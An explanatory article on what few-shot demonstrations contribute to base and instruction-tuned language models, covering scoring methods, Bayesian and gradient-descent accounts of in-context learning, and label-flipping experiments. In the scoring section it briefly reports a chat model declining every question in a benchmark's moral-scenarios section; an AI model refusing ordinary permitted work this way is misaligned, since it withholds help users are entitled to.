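# Few-shot examples in base and instruction-tuned language models: what they supply and how to read few-shot benchmark scores

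## What few-shot examples are, and how base and instruction-tuned models differ

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a task by placing a few solved examples in its input, before the question it has to answer. The input is called the prompt, and each solved example is called a demonstration, or few-shot example. A k-shot prompt has k demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Few-shot prompting matters most for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare their models. Benchmark scores often carry a label such as "5-shot", and it is not obvious how much of the score comes from the five examples.

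A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking one token after another. A base model has gone through only pretraining, in which it learns to continue a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model, or chat model, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and converse. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's library for running models, stresses that both kinds of model work by continuing a sequence of tokens. They differ in which continuations are likely.

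### One question in three prompts

Here is an invented question from school physics, as a zero-shot prompt:

```
A net force of 12 N acts on a 3 kg cart. What is the cart's acceleration?
A. 0.25 m/s²
B. 4 m/s²
C. 9 m/s²
D. 36 m/s²
Answer:
```

The correct choice is B. A base model may well write "B", because an answer is likely to follow the word "Answer:". It may also write "4 m/s²", or skip the answer and write another question, since exam papers contain one question after another. Without the closing "Answer:", another question becomes more likely. The textbook chapter *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a prompt asks for a French translation of a complaint about a hotel and the model may instead add another English sentence to the complaint. A chat model would almost certainly answer the physics question, but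 probably in its own format, with a line about force and mass first and the letter near the end.

A 3-shot prompt puts three solved questions in front:

```
Which quantity has the volt as its unit?
A. Current
B. Charge
C. Resistance
D. Potential difference
Answer: D

A car covers 100 m in 5 s at constant speed. What is its speed?
A. 0.05 m/s
B. 20 m/s
C. 95 m/s
D. 500 m/s
Answer: B

Which of these is a vector?
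A. Mass
B. Temperature
C. Velocity
D. Energy
Answer: C

A net force of 12 N acts on a 3 kg cart. What is the cart's acceleration?
A. 0.25 m/s²
B. 4 m/s²
C. 9 m/s²
D. 36 m/s²
Answer:
```

Now a single letter is by far the most likely continuation for a base model. The model then tends to invent a fifth question, which the evaluator cuts off. A chat model will often follow the pattern too, though some still explain their answers. None of the three demonstrations mentions force or acceleration.

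The third version uses a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's text from an instruction-tuned model's own. The prompt starts with a marker for the user's turn, followed by the question and its four options. Another marker then opens the model's turn, and the model writes from there. Templates differ even between chat models built on the same base model, and the wrong markers make performance drastically worse, according to Hugging Face. If the last marker is missing, a chat model may continue the user's message. Demonstrations can also go inside the template. *Chat Templates*, a guide to the benchmark-running program lm-evaluation-harness, describes its default: each example question becomes a user's turn and each example answer a model's turn, so the answers look like the model's own earlier replies.

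A base model has usually had little or no training on such markers, so its response to them is hard to predict. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving several base models 500 competition mathematics problems, with and without a template. A second model judged whether each output tried to answer the problem or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, which introduced the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and the paper describes it as a nearly pure base model.

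Qwen2.5 base models were an exception and answered every time without a template. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 38.2% with the bare question, 23.8% with four demonstrations and 0.0% with the conversation template that had suited the other families. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on text that joined questions to their answers, which would make them chat-like before any official post-training. Even without that explanation, the measurements show that a model labelled "base" does not always behave as described above.

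### Why GPT-3 made demonstrations the standard test

Before 2020, researchers usually got benchmark results by fine-tuning, which meant training a pretrained model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task and then testing it on that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and wanted to avoid needing a new dataset and training run for every task. They also worried that a model tuned on a narrow dataset picks up accidental regularities in it. They used demonstrations to tell the base model what to do, because a series of solved problems is ordinary text with an obvious continuation.

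"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested few-shot performance by drawing examples at random from the task's training set and putting as many into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stayed fixed. The paper also reports one-shot and zero-shot results, and notes that zero-shot is in some cases "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form an answer should take without seeing an example.

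On the LAMBADA benchmark, the examples seem to have helped GPT-3 by showing what form the answer should take. The task is to predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to other valid continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as filling in a blank and gave solved examples, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, below the zero-shot score, perhaps because the model needs several examples to pick up the pattern. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points in the few-shot version. The zero-shot run used a different layout from the others, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples. Still, the examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-3 anything about the missing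 words themselves.

### What post-training changes

OpenAI next trained GPT-3 to do what users ask. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how this training produced InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote example answers to users' prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The labellers also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs with a high predicted rank.

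OpenAI published a pair of outputs that show the effect. The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT started explaining. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of a list of writing prompts, so it is little evidence that GPT-3 had no information about the moon landing. OpenAI likewise argued that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

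Some evidence from inside the models fits this. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of true and false sentences, such as one placing Paris in France and one placing Seattle there. They copied the internal state from the true sentence into the run on the false one, at one layer and one token at a time, and mapped how far each copy shifted the output towards "true". A large shift indicates where the model stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, so post-training leaves simple facts where they were, at least in models of this size. But states copied from the tuned model into the base model often failed to produce this shift, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training also develops new representations of knowledge. The 2% figure also dates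 from 2022. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems has since become a much larger part of post-training, so a chat model today may be able to solve problems that its base model could not.

Post-training also does not remove the problem of format. A base model typically fails by not answering, while a chat model typically fails by answering in an unexpected form. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) found that chat models without examples tend to give wordy replies with openings like "Sure!". With added instructions about the form of the answer, zero-shot results in most languages matched or beat results with demonstrations. On question answering, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with these instructions and no examples than with examples and the original wording, but Llama 2-Chat did not. Formatting instructions can therefore partly replace demonstrations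 if the model follows instructions well enough.

### Four things a demonstration can supply

With the cart question in mind, a demonstration could help in any of these ways:

- It can supply the output format. "Answer: D" shows that the reply should be a bare letter, with no working and no units.
- It can supply the identity of the task. Three solved questions make it clear that the job is to answer a fourth, as opposed to writing more questions or translating them.
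- It can supply a new mapping from inputs to answers. Suppose every demonstration gives the letter after the correct one, so that B becomes C. No general knowledge of physics or exams would produce that rule, and the model has to get it from the examples.
- It can supply domain knowledge. A worked example stating that acceleration is net force divided by mass contains the law that the cart question needs.

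One demonstration can do several of these at once, so a rise in the score doesn't show which of them caused it. Jurafsky and Martin hold that the main benefit of examples is to show the task and the format, and that they don't provide relevant information about the right answer to a particular question. They add that the first example tends to bring the largest gain. This fits their view, since one or two examples should be enough to convey a format, but LAMBADA is a counterexample because the score dips with one example. Brown and colleagues were more guarded, and chose terms meant to stay neutral on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining, a distinction developed in later theory.

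GPT-3's results on factual questions show how hard it is to tell from scores alone what few-shot examples supply. Accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot on WebQuestions, and from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA. Both tests ask for facts without any reference text, and randomly chosen examples will rarely contain the fact that the next question asks for. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. That sounds right, and it would mean that most of the 27-point gain came from showing the model the format and task. But the experiment has no condition that would separate the effect of the examples' style from the effect of their content.

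### Two ways of scoring, and how each fails

Whether format matters to a score depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator appends each option to the prompt, looks up the probability the model gives it, and takes the most probable option as the answer, so the model doesn't write any text of its own. For the cart question, this can mean comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D after "Answer:".

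If the options are phrases, length gets in the way, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token on most tasks. On three datasets they used a different correction and divided:

P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the option's probability after a generic cue with no question, so a phrase that is common anyway loses its advantage.

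Likelihood scoring always yields an answer, which makes it attractive for base models, but it is sensitive to wording. "4 m/s²" and "4 metres per second squared" are the same answer, and each takes probability from the other. The score also depends on the format of the prompt. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models on ten multiple-choice datasets. They turned every option into a full statement and checked which statement the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the question or the list of options. Accuracy on this measure rose slowly with model size, whereas accuracy from prompted, written answers rose steeply. In a check on 51 of the models, accuracy from ordinary likelihood scoring, which keeps the question and options in the prompt, also rose steeply, so it too seems to depend on the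 model's skill at picking from a list.

Another problem with chat models is that the first token may not be the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability against the letter in the model's written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions. Accuracy was 41.0% by the written answer and 34.9% by the first token. For the Mistral models in the same test, the gap in accuracy was under one point, so the gap depends on how a particular model words its responses.

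The same study found that an example can bias first-token scoring. Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat opinion questions with a dummy example of the format that happened to end in "Answer: C". First-token scoring then picked C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply instructed the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

The alternative is answer extraction, in which the model writes a response and a program finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the reference. Either step can go wrong. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 instruction-tuned models zero-shot on 15 tasks and told them to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared a standard pattern-matching scorer with the verdicts of a language model that read the whole response. Human annotators agreed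 with those verdicts 97.5% of the time.

On mathematics questions with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B broke the required format in over 60% of its outputs, and the scorer underestimated its accuracy by 30.4 points, almost entirely because it could not find the answers. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 23.8 points, nearly all at the comparison step, which lowered it by about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models. Both are capable chat models that were given explicit instructions. Models that write freely can also refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat declined every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, and a scorer that reads text can only mark those wrong.

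Access to the model also limits the choice of scoring method. Likelihood scoring requires the model's token probabilities, and lm-evaluation-harness does not support it for services that accept only chat messages. Evaluators of such models have to extract answers from the generated text.

### Splitting the score in two

A simple formula keeps the two ingredients of a benchmark score apart:

S = K × F

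S is the score, K is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in any form, and F is the share of those correct answers that the scorer can read. An unreadable wrong answer doesn't lower the score, so Llama-3 70B could break the format in over 60% of its outputs and lose only about 29 points to unreadable answers.

The following numbers are invented. A base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly whether or not it sees demonstrations.

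| Invented case | K | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Same model, five demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.95 | 57% |
| Another model with less knowledge and tidy answers | 0.25 | 0.95 | 24% |

Without demonstrations, the scorer can read 24 of the 60 correct answers, and with five it can read 57. The score more than doubles, although the model has learned nothing about the subject. The model in the last row has the same 24% as the first row, but only 25% of its answers are correct and the scorer can already read nearly all of those. The two models can't be told apart by score alone. If the second model rose to 57% with examples, format could not explain the gain, because making every correct answer readable would raise its score only to 25%. A large gain from demonstrations is therefore stronger evidence of an improvement beyond format when F was already high,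 as it often is for a chat model on multiple-choice questions.

The formula assumes that the scorer never credits a wrong answer, which is roughly true of free-form mathematics. With likelihood scoring and four options, a model that guesses at random still gets about 25%, so a complete formula would need a second term for lucky guesses.

K also differs somewhat from knowledge. If a base model responds to the cart question with another question, it hasn't given the correct answer in any form, so K falls by definition, even if the model would have picked B after one example. Demonstrations can therefore raise K by revealing the task, without teaching any physics.

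Few-shot examples can also raise a model's score by teaching it physics, or lower it, for instance when examples that give only the answer letter lead the model to skip working it needed. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports results for five base models with and without worked examples, counting a question as solved if any of 20 sampled answers was correct. Twenty attempts give a model many chances to produce an answer the scorer can read, so format should matter less here, though it still matters. With examples, Llama-3B rose from 56.7% to 73.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and fell from 62.1% to 46.4% on the medical calculations of MedCalc. Qwen3-8B fell from 97.7% to 93.0% on GSM8K and rose from 52.1% to 72.4% on MedCalc. Scores rose in five of the paper's ten comparisons and fell in the other five, although the paper concludes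 that examples help base models.

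## What theory predicts about format, priors and learning from examples

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt or recognised one from pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical account of recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning means that a model adapts to a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Bayesian inference revises the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying its initial probability (the prior) by how likely the evidence would be under that hypothesis. The results are then rescaled to add up to one, giving the revised probabilities (the posterior).

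### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the next words better if it has inferred that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's concept. Suppose a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". A real biography would give Einstein's occupation after "German", so the prompt doesn't look like one. But the biography concept still explains the prompt better than most others, and under that concept the next word is probably "Polish".

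The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The first factor contains what the model would answer if it knew the concept, including the fact that Curie was Polish. Pretraining has already settled that part. Demonstrations work through the second factor, which follows from Bayes' rule:

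p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

Demonstrations can therefore raise accuracy without teaching the model anything. An example that gives Einstein's nationality indicates that the prompt is about nationalities, even though it provides no evidence about Curie's. The solved questions before the cart question work the same way.

The proof that this works needs several assumptions:

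- Each pretraining document comes from one concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. That is a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each.
- The language model has learned the distribution of pretraining text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is among those that generated the pretraining text, and no transition is impossible under it.
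- The separators between demonstrations, such as line breaks, don't point strongly to a wrong concept.

The right concept must also be distinguishable from the others. For each wrong concept, Xie and colleagues add up how far its token predictions differ from the right concept's over one demonstration. If each of these sums exceeds an error term for the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, the likelihood of the prompt under each wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. The prediction then approaches the best possible one. Longer demonstrations help because the input text is also evidence about the concept.

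*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) derives a similar exponential decay for prompts that also contain an instruction. The instruction enters the product as one more piece of evidence about the task, which would explain why a clear formatting instruction can replace some demonstrations. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) also treat instructions and role prompts as in-context learning. They cite a case in which a prompt that introduced a translation as the work of a masterful French translator did better than simple few-shot prompts.

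Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. It did not rise when the pretraining text had only one concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from pretraining. In some settings, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, and adding more recovered the lost accuracy. GPT-3 showed a similar dip on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes with the model's predictions at first.

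These results are for artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that pretraining builds a fast shortcut to the answer that a full Bayesian calculation would give. The account doesn't require a model to store a list of concepts and calculate with it.

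### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction into something researchers can test. Let x₁ to x_k be the inputs of the demonstrations and y₁ to y_k their labels. A model relies only on task recognition if

p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Suppose the model has the inputs and the labels but no information about which label belongs to which input. Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" are still enough to identify the task as judging sentiment. The model then applies what it learned about sentiment in pretraining, so wrongly paired labels should do little harm.

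Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the demonstrations, so it requires inputs to be paired with the right labels. If the demonstrations label happy reviews 7 and unhappy reviews 3, pretraining doesn't determine which number stands for which sentiment. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, even small models showed task recognition, while task learning improved with model size and with more demonstrations.

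The boundary between task recognition and task learning is less sharp than the equation suggests. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might match a new mapping to a pattern from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. They also wrote their definitions for classification, and these fit worked solutions badly. If a demonstration states that acceleration is force divided by mass, shuffling the pairs doesn't remove that law from the prompt. Under the definition, a model that used the law would only be recognising the task, even though it might have learned the law from the demonstration.

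### Two predictions from a narrower prior

Post-training fits into this picture as a change to the prior. A base model has met exams, forums, novels and lists of unanswered questions, and spreads its probability over many readings of a prompt. Training on helpful answers concentrates the probability on fewer readings. If that is all it does, the effect of demonstrations follows from a short formula:

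posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The odds are the probability that a reading is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and n is the number of demonstrations. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely each demonstration is under that reading than under the alternatives. All the numbers below are invented.

Take the reading "answer with a bare letter and stop". Suppose a base model gives it 5% before any demonstrations and an instruction-tuned model gives it 90%, and each demonstration is four times likelier under this reading. After five demonstrations the odds are

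- base model: 0.05/0.95 × 4⁵ ≈ 54, or about 98%;
- tuned model: 0.90/0.10 × 4⁵ = 9,216, or about 99.99%.

The base model gains 93 percentage points and the tuned model 10. These gains are in the probability that a model interprets the prompt in a particular way, and the score also depends on whether it can answer the questions. If both models can answer 60% of the questions correctly and the scorer accepts only bare letters, the base model's score rises from 3% to 59% and the tuned model's from 54% to 60%.

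Now suppose the demonstrations reverse the usual labels, so that happy reviews are "negative" and unhappy ones "positive". The base model gives this reading a prior probability of 1%, and the tuned model gives it 0.01%. Each demonstration is only twice as likely under the reversed reading as under the usual one, perhaps because the reviews are ambiguous. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the probability of the reversed reading to about 91% for the base model and about 9% for the tuned model.

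| Demonstrations | Bare letter, base | Bare letter, tuned | Reversed labels, base | Reversed labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 17% | 97% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.99% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 91% | 9% |

The same narrowing thus makes format examples redundant and contrary examples weak, though seven more contrary examples would still bring the tuned model to about 93%. How quickly examples shift a model depends on the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of four, as in the bare-letter case, the third demonstration adds the most. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the first example tends to help most, which would require a ratio well above four. With a ratio of 100, one demonstration would take the base model from 5% to 84%.

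The first prediction also assumes that post-training favours the format the benchmark requires. A chat model that strongly tends to explain its answers may give a low prior to answering with just a letter, so an example in that format runs contrary to its prior. A tuned model could therefore gain a lot from demonstrations of an unusual format, or keep its usual format despite them.

Some direct evidence supports treating post-training as a change of prior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to models' performance as demonstrations accumulated, with separate terms for the prior on each task and for knowledge of how to do it. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that tuning had lowered the prior on some behaviours without removing the knowledge. In toy models, small amounts of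 supervised fine-tuning also mainly changed the prior, but preference training changed the knowledge as well. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes demonstrations that bring out an ability the model already has from those that must override its expectations. It calls success with the second kind in-context steerability. The paper found less of it in tuned models and suggests that very strong priors may be one reason.

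Studies of contradictory statements in a prompt mostly point the same way. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning leaves the components that weigh memory against context largely in place, but makes models less likely to follow brief contradictions. Tuned models still follow a coherent false passage, perhaps because it has a higher likelihood ratio in the formula. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally followed contradictory context at least as much as their tuned versions did, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it more than its base model did. Post-training can also teach a model to give more weight to the prompt, which a single narrowing prior doesn't account for.

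### Why the arithmetic is only a guide

Multiplying by the same ratio for every demonstration assumes that each one is independent evidence, but five exam questions in an identical layout are closer to one observation repeated five times. Arora and colleagues allow for this kind of difference by fitting a coefficient that lets a demonstration count for more or less than one update. If each demonstration counted for half an update, the base model in the first prediction would reach only about 63% after five demonstrations.

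Real models also depart from exact Bayesian inference. If demonstrations are drawn independently from one task, their order should not affect an exact Bayesian prediction. But when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations in their artificial setting, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next patient's result. If it first invents results for more patients and adds them to the data, its prediction should stay the same on average, because it has received no new information. In simple synthetic experiments, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings.

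This rules out exact Bayesian inference, but the predictions above need only a rough version. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model's predictions can stay close to a Bayesian reference even when order affects them. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

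Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on a guessing game and on invented protein experiments. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. That improvement came from deliberate calculation, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a model reads five solved questions and immediately answers with a letter.

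### Theories in which the model really learns

Another family of theories compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a transformer, attention layers let each token draw on others in the prompt. The authors showed that one simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. For a linear rule y = Wx and N demonstrations, that step is

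ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting W is 0 and η is 0.2. The first step moves W to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second layer can perform another step, which moves W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct 6. The network's actual weights don't change. Swapping the two labels would change the result, so this is task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense.

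Von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified attention layers on random regression problems and found that the layers came to behave very much like this construction, though they expect it to explain only part of what full transformers do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such networks train on exactly the kind of problem they are later tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In-context learning also depends on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on the whole batch does not. Shen and colleagues found that the two procedures behaved differently in experiments on LLaMA-7B, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

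Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general equivalence. In a transformer block, a small feed-forward network processes the output of the attention layer. Let a be that output without the demonstrations and δ the change they cause. Removing the demonstrations and adding the following matrix to the feed-forward network's first weights W gives exactly the same result:

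ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Dherin and colleagues argue that this may help explain how models pick up patterns that weren't in their training data. But the equation holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't by itself show that useful learning takes place.

The Bayesian account can accommodate real learning if the prior is broad enough. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on sets of related tasks. In one set, the model is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. A memorising strategy assumes the urn is one of those used in training. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture of colours and estimates it from the draws, so it also works for a new urn. Both are Bayesian and differ only in the prior. More varied training tasks pushed the transformers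 towards generalising, while longer training on a moderately varied set pushed them back towards memorising. Bayesian learners therefore need not show the failure on unseen concepts found in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

### Competition between the two abilities in pretraining

Task recognition and task learning seem to rely partly on different components. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate attention heads (parallel units in an attention layer) for each. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy.

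The two abilities can also develop at each other's expense. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested base models saved at successive points in pretraining. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels in the demonstrations, and learning by accuracy with arbitrary symbols as labels. They counted an interval as competition if one accuracy rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. All the models had such intervals, which made up more than half of pretraining in some models. Two unrelated, fluctuating scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the count alone is modest evidence of a trade-off.

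Wang, Tang and colleagues also measured the intensity of competition, as the loss in one ability relative to the gain in the other. Models whose competition was more intense on average tended to have worse few-shot performance at the end of training (correlation −0.591). In the Pythia family, whose members differ mainly in size, competition started earlier in larger models but was generally weaker, perhaps because they have room for both abilities. The correlation suggests that base models can differ in their balance of recognition and learning before post-training. It doesn't establish that competition causes poor performance, because it comes from a small number of models that also differ in size and training data.

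## Experiments that change the labels in the examples

If a model uses demonstrations only to recognise the task, wrong labels should hardly affect its performance. Researchers test this by keeping a prompt's inputs and layout and changing only the labels. Most of these experiments use classification tasks, in which every label comes from a small fixed set such as "positive" and "negative".

An experimenter can assign the labels at random, reverse them so that positive reviews are labeled "negative", or replace them with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". The table shows roughly what a model that can judge sentiment with 90% accuracy would score if it relied only on task recognition or only on task learning.

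| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Reversed, marked against the original answers | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | 50% | 90% |

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) stresses that random and reversed labels test different things. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so on average they support neither the usual rule nor its opposite, and the model can rely on its prior. Reversed labels all support the opposite rule. A model can therefore be unaffected by random labels and still follow reversed ones.

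### Random labels cost little

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including the base version of GPT-3. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets to save money. They scored each model in two ways. The direct method is ordinary likelihood scoring of the labels, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

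Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a follow-up on nine datasets, models scored higher with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples. With every label wrong, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Scores also rose little beyond eight examples, as one would expect if the examples mainly identify the task.

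Some of the small losses from wrong labels are weak evidence that correct labels matter little. Min and colleagues note that several models scored by the direct method were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. Wrong labels could hardly lower the scores in those cases. The finding is more convincing where correctly labeled demonstrations clearly helped.

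### What the rest of the example contributes

Min and colleagues then replaced the inputs in the demonstrations with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, which lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method but by at most 2 under the channel method, which doesn't require the model to predict a label. When the demonstrations contained only inputs or only labels, scores were about the same as with no demonstrations, or worse.

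"Format" in this experiment means the alternation of inputs and labels, not the readability of answers. The evaluator always chose among the permitted labels, so every answer was readable and F was 1 throughout in the formula S = K × F. The gains therefore came from showing the model which kinds of text and labels belong to the task, which helped it compare the labels more accurately.

The sixth model, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large after further training on many datasets, with demonstrations in the training prompts. Random labels lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. With direct scoring, it kept 95% of its gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice when the demonstrations were random sentences with randomly chosen labels. Min and colleagues suspect that this training taught the model to use the simplest cues, such as format, and to ignore the rest. They also expected their findings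 to hold for models that follow instructions, because they think instructions, like demonstrations, mainly bring out abilities a model already has. But MetaICL is a single small model, and later experiments on larger tuned models had more mixed results.

### When correct labels matter

Some results differ greatly from the averages. On a financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also acknowledge a reply by Yoo, Kim and colleagues, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), which found that reversed labels substantially lowered classification performance. The two papers' measurements partly differ because Yoo and colleagues estimated the effect of random labels by interpolating from results with reversed ones, whereas Min and colleagues drew the labels at random.

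Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) took a middle position in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, quotes their conclusion that examples in the prompt cannot overcome the lasting effect of relationships a model learned in pretraining.

Model size and the number of demonstrations explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues tested base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. They compared correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as numbers. They randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every prompt because "0" suggests "negative". With random labels, scores changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations.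 With abstract labels, scores rose steeply in the large models. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested scored as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

These are the results of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on detecting hate speech in tweets:

| Demonstrations | Random labels | Abstract labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 55% | 59% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% | 64% |
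| 32 | 57% | 64% | 66% |

The loss from random labels grows from 3 points to 9. Each score comes from only 150 tweets and could be off by several points, but the averages over all the datasets show the same trend. Many of Min and colleagues' models were small and were given 16 demonstrations, and Pan and colleagues' results would roughly predict a small loss for such models.
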